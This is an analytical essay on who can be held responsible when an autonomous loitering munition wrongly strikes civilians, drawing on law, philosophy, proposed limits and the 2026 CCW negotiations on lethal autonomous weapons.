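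After a munition has mistakenly hit a bus, it is easier to hold people responsible for another such strike. Suppose the commander reads a report on the first strike and then lets the same user search the same road with the same software. The user now knows that the software mistakes buses for armour. If she launches again without caring whether it hits another bus, a court that accepts recklessness may convict her, and the commander can hardly claim to have had no warning. Command responsibility is therefore more useful against an army that repeats a mistake than against one making it for the first time.

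Programmers are even harder to convict. The most suitable charge would be aiding and abetting, but the Rome Statute requires that the helper act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. An engineer who trained the software on too few pictures of buses had no such purpose. She may also have finished her work years before the war, which makes her work harder to connect to the conflict. Updating the software weekly during a war would connect engineers much more closely to the fighting, but it still wouldn't show that they intended to facilitate a crime.

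### The state

A state can be responsible for the strike on the bus even if no individual is guilty. The conduct must breach one of the state's international obligations and be attributable to the state. The user's conduct meets the second condition because she is a soldier, and her official acts count as the state's. The general rules on state responsibility do not require proof that anyone was at fault, although a particular obligation may.

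Whether hitting the bus breached an obligation is more disputed. The treaty forbids making civilians "the object of attack", and some lawyers read this as covering only deliberate attacks. Others answer that the ban on indiscriminate attacks contains no such limit. The United States says that unintended harm from an accident or equipment malfunction is not in itself a violation. Switzerland holds that states remain legally responsible for unlawful acts and harm caused by their autonomous weapons, "including due to malfunction".

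The American position helps the state less here than it might seem to, because the munition did not malfunction. Its software wrongly accepted 1% of civilian vehicles as targets in tests and made the same kind of error on the road, so the state chose to use a weapon with a known error rate in heavy traffic. The state would have a better argument if a faulty cable had sent the munition into the bus.

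The state's failure may also be the sum of several people's omissions. A tester may never have tried the software on buses, a staff officer may not have passed on a traffic count, and the user may not have asked for one. None of them has committed a war crime, but together they may have skipped checks that the state had a duty to make. The law of state responsibility is much better suited to this kind of failure than criminal law. The user's ignorance of the specific target also protects the state less than it protects her, because the state is judged on whether the army as a whole did what was feasible.

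A state responsible for a violation must stop it and make full reparation. But the passengers' families usually depend on their own government to bring a claim, and international courts can hear one only if both states have accepted their jurisdiction. After the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability. If the families' own government had hit the bus in a civil war, perhaps no foreign government would have cared enough to bring a case.

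### The maker

The families could also sue the company that made the munition. They would not have to prove that anyone intended to kill civilians. In an ordinary product liability case, they might argue that the software had a defective design, or that the company failed to warn the army that the munition mistook buses for armoured vehicles. The user's ignorance would support the second argument, especially if the company had known about the problem and left it out of the manual.

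Such a case can be difficult to win under American law. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the father of a Marine pilot who drowned in a crashed helicopter claimed that its escape hatch was defectively designed. The Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that only the contractor knew about. If the army had specified a false-match rate of no more than 1%, and the company delivered that, this defence would probably defeat the families' claim. The defence would be weaker if the company had promised 0.1%, or had hidden what it knew about buses.

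A second obstacle is that the strike happened in combat. Relatives of the airliner's passengers sued the United States and companies that had helped build the *Vincennes*'s air-defence system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both, because American law bars suits over the military's combat activities in wartime. Other countries have different rules, but families must still find a court that will hear a case about a foreign war, and then persuade it to order a weapons company to disclose secret software.

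### The argument for a responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in his 2007 paper *Killer Robots* that it is wrong to use weapons that leave nobody responsible for the deaths they cause. He thought a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for each death, partly because respect for the enemy's people requires it. He considered three candidates for this responsibility and rejected them all. The programmers may have warned that the weapon would sometimes attack the wrong target, and they cannot control what a learning machine does later. The commander accepted a risk by sending the weapon, but Sparrow thought it unfair to blame the commander for choices the weapon truly makes for itself. The machine cannot be responsible because it cannot suffer and so cannot be punished.

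*Mind the Gap*, a 2015 report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, reached a similar conclusion on legal grounds. It argued that courts could convict people who deliberately used such a weapon to commit a crime, but that neither criminal law nor command responsibility would cover unforeseen killings. It also found that rules like those in *Boyle* and *Koohi* would block civil claims. Human Rights Watch used these findings to support a ban.

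In the bus case, the legal argument is stronger than the philosophical one. Sparrow was thinking of machines far more sophisticated than an image classifier, with reasons of their own for what they do. The software in the bus strike only mislabelled a picture, and its makers knew roughly how often it did so. People chose the profile, the road and the length of the search, so it isn't obviously unfair to blame them. But there is a legal gap, at least at the ICC, where a user who knowingly takes an even chance of killing civilians will probably go free. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) emphasizes the victims, who lose their right to a remedy if nobody can work out who decided to kill.

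Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, replied in 2023 that the same gap already exists for human soldiers. A soldier who attacks a vehicle, honestly believing it is an enemy tank, has not committed a war crime. In Heller's view, autonomous weapons would be a problem only if they widened the gap, and he expects them to make fewer mistakes than people.

An American strike in Kabul on August 29, 2021 supports the first part of his reply. A drone crew watched a white car for hours, took its driver for a terrorist and fired a missile that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. An Air Force inquiry found errors but no violation of the law, and the Pentagon punished nobody, even though a person had chosen the target on a video feed.

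Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, agrees that the existing gap is wide but rejects it as a standard. She also doubts that anyone can compare the two gaps. Armies publish few figures on how often people choose the wrong target, and people and software increasingly choose targets together, so both may contribute to a single mistake. Bo adds that no court had yet heard a war crimes case about an autonomous weapon or AI-assisted targeting, so these predictions remain untested.

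Heller's comparison also leaves out a difference between Kabul and the bus. Investigators could ask the Kabul crew what they had seen and why they thought the car was dangerous. Nobody had any belief about the bus until it had been destroyed, so an investigator would have to ask what the user believed about everything the munition might mistake for armour, and whether she had good grounds for believing it.

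### Blaming the decision to launch

One answer to Sparrow is that the user is responsible for launching without adequate knowledge. A driver who sets off in thick fog without headlights is not excused because she never saw the cyclist she hit. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, compares an expert archer, who waits for a lull in the wind, with a novice who shoots rashly. Neither can steer the arrow after releasing it, but the expert has far more control over where it lands.

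This argument works well if the user knew that the road was busy or did not bother to find out. It works less well if her superiors had kept the test results from her, because then most of the blame belongs to them. It gives no reason to blame her if she launched with adequate knowledge, for example if a week of drone footage had shown an almost empty road and a landslide diverted buses onto it that morning.

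Sparrow would have to count that last case as a gap. But if a gunner had shelled a road junction on the same evidence and hit the same bus, most people would call it a terrible accident and would not conclude that artillery was immoral. The argument therefore closes the most morally important part of the gap. It doesn't close the legal gap by itself, because the ICC would still need a law that makes recklessness enough for a conviction.

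People may be too quick to blame the user. Bo cites research on air crashes which found that investigators kept holding pilots responsible even as computers controlled more of the flying. An army could similarly punish a lieutenant for pressing the launch button but not the officials who bought the software without testing it on buses.

### Instructions fixed in advance

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes that before using an autonomous weapon, commanders write an "advance control directive" setting out what it may do. The model is the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they would refuse if they became too ill to say so. Patients can direct their care months in advance, and Devitt thinks commanders could likewise remain responsible for what a weapon does when nobody is in contact with it. They would prepare by working through many simulated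 situations, slowing down fast decisions and speeding up long, dull missions so that a person could follow them.

For the munition on the road, a directive might allow strikes only on certain types of vehicle, only if a drone had counted fewer than ten civilian vehicles an hour, and only within thirty minutes of that count. It might also forbid any strike if the software's confidence was below a set level. A named commander would sign it. After the strike, an inquiry could compare the munition's behaviour with the document:

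- If the munition searched for longer than the directive allowed, the inquiry would look for a technical fault or for someone who had changed the settings.
- If the user launched without the traffic count, she disobeyed the directive.
- If everybody followed the directive and it permitted a search on a road full of buses, the commander who signed it would have to explain why.

This would make it much easier to find out who decided what. A careful commander would still not be guilty of a bad outcome, and the directive could not cover an event nobody had imagined, such as a landslide. Devitt acknowledges that medical directives have often failed to improve the outcomes that matter, because illness rarely follows the course the patient expected. Unlike a patient, a machine cannot reconsider the agreement, but the traffic can still change after the agreement is made.

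The commander must also be able to refuse to sign. Devitt holds that people are responsible only if they decide freely, know enough about the circumstances and are capable of acting on what they know. A commander who has seen only the favourable test results does not know enough. One who hurriedly signs thirty directives because headquarters wants the munitions launched may not meet any of the three conditions. In such a case, an inquiry could use the signature to decide whom to question first, but could learn little else from it.

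### Paying without proof of fault

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, suggests treating such strikes more like industrial accidents. In her 2016 article *War Torts*, she argued that autonomous weapons will sometimes do things that look like war crimes although nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. Criminal law is poorly suited to these cases, so she proposed that states should have to pay for the harm, much as a company that uses explosives may have to pay for damage even if it took every care. In 2022 she extended the proposal to other weapons and to civilian harm from lawful attacks.

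This would help the families of the bus passengers a great deal, because they would have to prove only that the state's munition hit the bus and what they had lost. Their claim would not depend on what the user knew about the specific target, whether anyone could have foreseen the landslide, or whether a 1% error rate counts as a malfunction.

Space law offers a precedent. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches an object into space must pay for any damage it does on the ground, whether or not anyone was at fault. The Soviet Union paid Canada three million Canadian dollars after a nuclear-powered satellite broke up over northern Canada in 1978. Nobody doubted whose satellite it was, but two armies at war may use the same type of munition and each blame the other for a wrong strike.

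Having to pay could also change how armies behave. Suppose a state had to pay $300,000 for each of the nine passengers, roughly what the United States paid for each wage-earner on the Iranian airliner. That comes to $2.7 million. If every wrong strike cost the same, the expected payment for a two-hour search would be about $1.4 million on the busy road and $230,000 on the quiet one. An army that watches its budget would have a reason to count the traffic first, or to have an operator watch the video feed.

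A rich army might simply pay, though, and some families would rather see someone convicted than receive money. The bigger problem is that states would have to agree to the scheme. Many already make voluntary condolence payments, partly because these create no legal duty to pay the next family. Crootof's proposal deals with who pays for the bus better than any existing law does, but it isn't meant to establish who was to blame, so it would have to work alongside criminal law.

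### The records an inquiry would need

All of these forms of responsibility depend on records. Outsiders can rarely establish even whether a munition chose its own target. An army investigating itself has a much better chance if it has kept the right records.

| Record | What it could show about the bus |
|---|---|
| Launch order and settings | The search area, time limit, target profile and confidence level, and who approved them |
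| Traffic and intelligence reports | Whether the user knew, or could have learned, that buses used the road |
| Legal review, manual and training records | Whether the army had approved such a search, and what it had told the user about the software's mistakes |
| Test results and the exact software version | Whether anyone had tried the software on buses, and how often it mistook them for armour |
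| The munition's images and detection log | What the camera recorded, and how the software classified it |
| Video and radio-link records | Whether anyone could see the bus, and whether there was time to abort |
| Reports of earlier incidents | Whether commanders already had reason to expect this mistake |

The records in the first three rows matter most for the user's guilt, because they bear on what she knew at launch. They are also the easiest to keep, because they exist before launch and are not destroyed with the munition. If jamming stops the munition from transmitting its images and detections, only a recorder that survives the explosion can preserve them.

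A log may record that the software classified its target as an armoured vehicle with 93% confidence, but not why. Investigators can run the same version of the software on the recorded images, and then on pictures of other buses. If it mistakes every bus of that model for armour, testers could have found the error, and the inquiry should turn to them. It will be much harder to argue that anyone should have foreseen the error if it occurs only with one odd combination of mud, shadow and angle.

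Britain has argued that automatic recording might improve accountability, and the United States has made a similar point. An autonomous munition's record may be better than a frightened soldier's memory. But Bo and colleagues report complaints that armies' internal inquiries often rely on missing or inadequate recordings, prefer military witnesses to civilian ones, and treat each incident separately. Outside investigators generally cannot insist on seeing an army's records without a binding decision from the UN Security Council.

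The type of inquiry also matters. Criminal investigators look for a guilty person and may close the file when they don't find one. Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States also hold administrative inquiries, which can examine failures that are not crimes, such as the missing tests on buses. Bo and colleagues want armies to hold administrative inquiries routinely, and conclude that a state should not use an autonomous weapon that would prevent it from tracing what went wrong.

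Landmines offer a modest precedent, and Oxford Political Review also draws lessons about accountability from them. An international protocol requires armies to record where they lay mines so that the mines can be found and cleared later. A similar rule for munitions that select their own targets could require the army to store the search area, time limit, target profile and software version for every launch, and the name of the person who approved it. These records would need very little storage space, and the army could not plausibly claim that the explosion had destroyed them.

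## Limits on area, time and targets, and the rules proposed or adopted

Trials and compensation come after people have died, but an army can also limit beforehand how much the user may leave to the munition. In their 2020 study for SIPRI and the ICRC, Boulanin and colleagues sort such limits into controls on the weapon's settings, controls on where the army uses it, and human supervision. Each reduces some of the user's uncertainty about which target the munition will hit, when and where, but each also has a military disadvantage.

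### Limits on the munition's settings

The user, or the army that writes her orders, can limit the types of target, the search area and the search time. An army can also choose a smaller warhead, or a munition that shuts itself down if something goes wrong.

A narrower list of targets makes it easier to predict what the munition will hit. But a munition that may attack only one model of radar will fly past a missile launcher parked next to the radar. An enemy who learns what is on the list can also switch to equipment that isn't, for example by mounting rockets on ordinary lorries.

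A time limit mainly narrows when a strike could come. On the invented busy road, it made a wrong strike less likely only because the munition often ran out of time before striking anything. A time limit has another drawback against radars, where a Harpy can be useful even if it never dives. A radar crew that fears it will keep the radar off, and aircraft can then fly past more safely. To keep up that threat for nine hours, the endurance IAI advertises, an army would need one munition without a time limit, or eighteen used in succession if each may search for only half an hour.

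The army could reduce this drawback by having an operator renew the permission over the radio link every half-hour, after checking for news about the area. The enemy could end the search by jamming the link, since the permission would then lapse, but the munition would never be searching on the basis of a traffic report from that morning.

An area limit mainly narrows where a strike could come, and it works badly against targets that move. Suppose a reconnaissance aircraft spots a radar lorry that can drive in any direction at 40 kilometres an hour. A circular search area of 100 square kilometres centred on that spot has a radius of about 5.6 kilometres, so the lorry could leave it in about eight and a half minutes. After half an hour the lorry could be anywhere within 20 kilometres, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres, though it would probably have to keep to roads.

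An army that limits its munitions to 100 square kilometres must therefore launch them from close by or keep watching the lorry until they arrive. If it can keep watching the lorry, it can probably assign the munition that particular lorry and doesn't need to let the munition choose. A tight area limit hinders the army least when the target can't move, or when terrain such as a closed valley keeps it inside the area.

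A smaller warhead puts fewer bystanders within reach of the blast, but it may fail to destroy a tank. The user is still just as uncertain about the target, time and place of the strike.

### Limits on the place

Boulanin and colleagues also suggest using autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians, or keeping civilians away while the weapon is active. This reduces false matches. The exact place of the strike also matters less when no civilians are near the target. The user still doesn't know when the strike will come, but that matters less as long as civilians stay out of the area.

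Restricting these munitions to empty country is a serious military disadvantage because armies fight over towns and roads. If an army may let its munitions search for targets on their own only in empty country, its enemy has a reason to move into the nearest village. That move is illegal if its purpose is to shield military equipment, but it may well work.

Keeping civilians out of an area is harder than finding one without them. It usually requires control of the ground, which armies lack behind enemy lines, where they most want to send these munitions. Warning people to leave also alerts the enemy to the attack. Those who stay are still civilians, and villages near the front that seem abandoned may have pensioners living in the cellars. Restricting the munitions to areas without civilians is most practical at sea, in deserts and at high altitude.

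### Supervision

An operator who approves each strike knows the target, the place and roughly the time just before the munition dives. No limit on area, time or targets gives the user that much knowledge. But approving each strike requires a radio link, which an enemy can jam and whose transmissions may help the enemy find the operator. It also occupies trained soldiers, especially if the army wants each of them to watch only one munition at a time.

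The three kinds of control can partly replace one another. An army that expects to lose the link can choose a smaller area and a shorter search, while one with a good link can allow a larger area. Boulanin and colleagues want armies to combine the controls until the user has "reasonable certainty" about the effects of the attack. Settings might be enough for a Harpy in an uninhabited valley, but only approval of each strike seems likely to be enough for a munition searching for lorries in a town.

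In 2023 a group of government experts meeting in Geneva agreed by consensus that states should, when necessary, limit the types of targets autonomous weapons can attack and the duration, area and scale of their use. The agreement is not binding, and the words "when necessary" let each government decide whether to apply the limits. States disagree about which of these limits should be compulsory.

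### Two proposals for new rules

Since 2021, the ICRC has called for a treaty that would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict the rest. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reported in August that the United Nations had joined the ICRC in calling for both bans. They would cover weapons whose effects the user cannot predict and weapons aimed at people, the latter because, in an ICRC expert's view, they treat a human life as something for sensors and algorithms to process.

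Under the ICRC's restrictions, the remaining weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, and only where there are no civilians. The treaty would also limit how long, how widely and how often they could strike, and require supervision that lets a person intervene or switch the weapon off in time. These are largely the controls that Boulanin and colleagues describe, but the treaty would make them compulsory. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a paper for the autumn's negotiators, cites early in its case for a new protocol that the user does not know what the weapon will strike, or when or where.

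The ban on unpredictable weapons is hard to define, since the ICRC considers all autonomous weapons unpredictable to some degree. It presumably means to ban weapons whose opaque software keeps changing after launch, for example, and not a Harpy searching an uninhabited valley. Many munitions would fall between these cases, so negotiators would have to decide how much uncertainty is too much.

The ban on targeting people is much clearer. It would affect many products, because 14 of the 24 models in the 2023 catalogue have people among their intended targets. Their makers could still sell them with software that requires an operator's approval. The ban would not protect the crew of a tank, because the tank itself is the target. A soldier on a motorcycle is a harder case, because a profile of a motorcycle with a rider is partly a profile of a person. The ban would most weaken a small unit trying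 to stop an infantry assault while its radio links are jammed.

Bode and Watts propose binding rules specifically for loitering munitions. These would preserve real-time human assessment of each target and keep machine learning out of targeting. They would also forbid autonomous use in populated areas and limit how long and over how large an area the munitions may operate.

Taken literally, the first of these rules goes further than the ICRC's proposal. A Harpy searching for radars by itself in an empty desert could comply with the ICRC's restrictions if somebody could switch it off, but it would break the first rule because nobody would assess the particular radar before the strike. If the first rule already excludes such strikes everywhere, it is unclear why Bode and Watts need a separate rule against autonomous use in towns. Perhaps they mean the later rules as a fallback for states that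 reject the first, or as a safeguard in case approval becomes a formality.

Their ban on machine learning is also stricter than the ICRC's approach, which depends on whether the weapon's effects are predictable. The ban could rule out software that only points out a lorry to an operator, which Ukrainian and Russian forces would be very reluctant to give up. It might also make some strikes worse by leaving armies with cruder munitions that attack any hot engine.

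A ban on recognition programs would be easier to enforce than a rule about what the operator did. Investigators can sometimes find such a program in the wreckage, as they did in Ukraine, but they can rarely find out whether a person approved the strike.

### The case for relying on existing law

Russia and the United States are among the states that oppose new binding rules because they consider existing law sufficient, as The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported in August. Their argument deserves serious consideration because the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to every weapon, and a user who sends a munition with poor recognition software over a busy road probably already breaks them.

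Even some campaigners for a treaty have made statements that support this argument. In January 2026, Human Rights Watch complained in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) that the prohibitions in the draft under discussion "largely reiterate existing international humanitarian law". It called for more specific prohibitions, including a ban on systems that target people. A sceptic could instead conclude that a treaty like the draft would add little.

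Defenders of existing law also worry that rules written for today's technology would become outdated. If recognition software came to make far fewer mistakes than soldiers, a ban on it could lead to more civilian deaths. They can also argue that a treaty binds only the states that join, so a careful army might give up a weapon that its enemy keeps. The United States prefers voluntary norms, which governments can agree on faster and revise more easily. One example is its 2023 political declaration on military AI, which more than fifty states have endorsed.

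The states that call existing law sufficient disagree about what it requires, which weakens their argument. They and their lawyers dispute whether "any enemy radar in this valley" is a specific military objective, how certain an attacker must be, and whether a person must be able to cancel an attack. Sending the same munition over the same valley could therefore be lawful according to one army's lawyers and unlawful according to another's.

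Governments could settle some of these questions without a treaty, by publishing their interpretations of the law or revising their military manuals. A treaty that needed everyone's agreement might only restate the disputes in vaguer words. The case for a treaty is stronger for a ban on using these weapons to target people, because existing law contains no such ban and the rule would be fairly easy to state. Better manuals also would not help an ICC prosecutor who could prove only that the user had been reckless.

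### "Identify, select, and engage"

States have debated these issues since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its five protocols each deal with a type of weapon, including mines and blinding lasers. An expert group took over the discussions in 2017. In 2023 the parties asked the group to draw up elements of an "instrument", which could be either a binding treaty or a political declaration. This was the group's first three-year mandate, and the parties hoped it would finish before the end of 2025, according to the Netherlands Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, but the group needed all three years.

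The expert group spent much of its time on the definition of an autonomous weapon, because the definition determines which weapons the new rules would cover. The July 2024 draft, reproduced in Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), described a weapon system that "can select and engage a target" after activation. By December 2025, the wording in the group's own draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), was "identify, select, and engage". The draft of June 5, 2026 kept those three verbs and specified that the weapon does this without intervention by a human operating the system.

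Adding "identify" could leave out some weapons. Suppose analysts find three enemy tanks and store a picture of each in a munition, which then chooses one by itself and dives at it. The munition has selected and engaged a target, so the 2024 wording seems to cover it. But people identified the tanks, so a state could argue that the 2026 wording does not cover it. The gap may be harmless here, since people have checked all three tanks.

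A broad meaning of "select" would leave a bigger gap. Sari points out that selecting a target could include a person's earlier choice of a category of targets. On that reading, the Harpy's user takes part in the selection when she decides to attack radars, and a state could claim that the Harpy does not select targets without human intervention. If "select" means only finding and choosing the individual object, the Harpy does it alone. Sari traces how the expert group alternated between broad and narrow readings, and thinks the list of verbs matters less than which tasks the person and the weapon each perform.

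The negotiators also disagreed about whether the definition should depend on a weapon's purpose or its capability. At the group's final session, one delegation wanted it to describe a combination of components "to" identify, select and engage a target, and opposed returning to a system that "can" do so. Under a definition based on purpose, makers who advertise a munition as operator-guided could say it was not intended for autonomous attack, even if its software could strike without approval. The United Nations transcript of the September session records the understanding that design purpose and primary function are irrelevant, and that the definition depends on "what a system is capable of doing".

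### What counts as a group of targets

Sub-paragraph 1A may be the most important part of the June text for loitering munitions. It excludes weapons when people have determined the specific target or group of targets. The exclusion makes sense for a specific target, because it leaves out lock-on, but the word "group" is a problem.

A group can be a set of particular objects, such as the three radars a reconnaissance aircraft photographed this morning, or everything that fits a description, such as all enemy radars in a valley. The user of a munition that selects its own target always determines a group in the second sense, because she sets the search area and the target profile before launch. If that were enough to exclude a weapon from the definition, the definition would exclude nearly all the weapons that the negotiators had spent twelve years discussing.

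The table compares the two readings for five missions.

| Mission | If people must already have found the members of the group | If a description and an area are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Follow and strike a lorry that the operator has picked | Not covered | Not covered |
| Strike whichever of three located radars transmits first | Not covered | Not covered |
| Strike a tank from a formation that has since scattered | Depends on whether the munition can tell its tanks from others | Not covered |
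| Strike any enemy radar of one type in a valley | Covered | Not covered |
| Strike any military vehicle on a busy road | Covered | Not covered |

A munition outside the definition would still have to comply with existing law, but not with the new instrument's limits on area, time and supervision. On the second reading, those limits would therefore not cover the missions in the last two rows, where the user most needs them.

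During the September session, the chair proposed putting "specific" before "group of targets". The addition favours the narrower reading, since "every enemy radar in the valley" is not very specific. According to a United Nations transcript, Nigeria supported the change but said that the paragraph as a whole gave clarity about "predetermined target parameters". A target profile is a set of such parameters, so Nigeria may still have had the broader reading in mind.

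Under the recorded understanding, a specific group is one that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack "have themselves determined". That rules out a group the software puts together in flight, but does not by itself settle whether people can determine a group by describing it. A clearer rule would count a group as specific only if, at launch, the user could point to each member on a map or in a photograph. The tanks that scattered would then remain a specific group only if the munition could recognise those particular tanks, not just tanks of the same model.

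Another dispute concerned time, because one version of the exclusion also required people to determine "the moment of engagement". According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation objected that the essential question is who determines the target, and that the exact moment when the weapon carries out that choice is less important. The addition would affect a munition that waits above a known radar until the radar's crew switches it on. A person has chosen the radar, but the crew determines when the strike happens, and a bus may have stopped beside the radar by then. The delegation was right that this is not delegated targeting, but the addition would have taken into account that the user may not know who will be near the target.

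### Two more years of talks

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026, according to its chair's remarks in the public United Nations transcript of a preparatory meeting. In an earlier working paper, the ICRC had called the draft's elements a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a binding treaty, although it wanted to add to them. The director of Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

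The next step was the CCW's review conference in Geneva in November, held only once every five years. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol there. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it. But the CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

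The most detailed account of the last night is Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), published by Lex International, an advocacy group that favours a treaty. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, November 21, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer included a commitment to a binding result. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

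The parties agreed to develop an instrument by consensus in 2027 and 2028, and then decide whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told reporters that the glass was half full or half empty, according to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty.

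The pessimists seem to have the stronger case. Either Russia or the United States can still block binding rules in 2028, and the parties have deleted the phrase that most clearly described what such rules would contain. The group may still produce a clearer text, and both countries agreed to keep working on one.

Support is much broader in the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. On December 1, 2025, the Assembly voted 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, to adopt *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), a resolution that asked the CCW's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, had approved it that November by 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). In the autumn of 2026, support in the committee for that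 year's resolution apparently rose to 163 states, according to the headline of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

A government can vote for future negotiations without accepting any particular limit, and General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, so these votes do not mean that more than 160 states would sign a ban. But they suggest that a treaty could attract many members if its supporters left the CCW. In 2024, Article 36 had already recommended a forum "where progress cannot be blocked", and Løvold draws the same conclusion from the night in Geneva.

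Supporters of the ban on anti-personnel mines took that route in the 1990s, and most states eventually joined. But Lex International lists the United States, Russia, India and Israel among the main opponents of negotiations. Israel makes the Harpy and India has bought it, so a treaty without them would not directly restrict some of the munitions it was most clearly meant to cover. It could still stop its members from buying such weapons, and might make other states more reluctant to use them. States may also abandon such commitments. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave the mine ban because they feared a Russian attack.

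### American and British policy

Until there is a treaty, much of what users may delegate to a weapon depends on their own army's rules. The American directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They can exercise that judgment before launch, when they set the area and the target profile, so the directive does not require anyone to approve each strike.

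The 2023 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a period and an area consistent with what its commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must stop or seek further instructions. The directive sets no maximum in minutes or square kilometres, so a nine-hour search could comply if the commander and operator intended it.

Under the Pentagon's 2023 directive, senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before soldiers receive them. The exceptions include supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles. A new American munition that searched for radars by itself would need both reviews, unless the deputy defense secretary waived them because of an urgent military need. The president gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, and that period ended on September 3,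 2026, so the 2023 wording may no longer be current. Just Security argued in July that the directive's definitions needed an update but no overhaul.

Britain says it will not accept weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase from its 2022 policy on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. The policy does not rule out putting AI in weapons. In 2023 Britain joined the United States and several allies in proposing draft articles based on existing law. BriefTea's *Russia blocks UN treaty on autonomous weapons, defying 100+ nations*, which summarises a Guardian report, lists Britain, France, Germany and the United States among the states that resisted binding rules in November 2026.

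Britain also plans to rely much more on expendable weapons. Its Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 recommended that "consumables", including shells, missiles and one-way drones, make up 40% of the army's future mix. Many of these could be loitering munitions whose operators pick every target. The 2022 policy leaves open whether a user has been involved enough if they carefully check an empty valley, set a time limit and then send a loitering munition to search it by itself.
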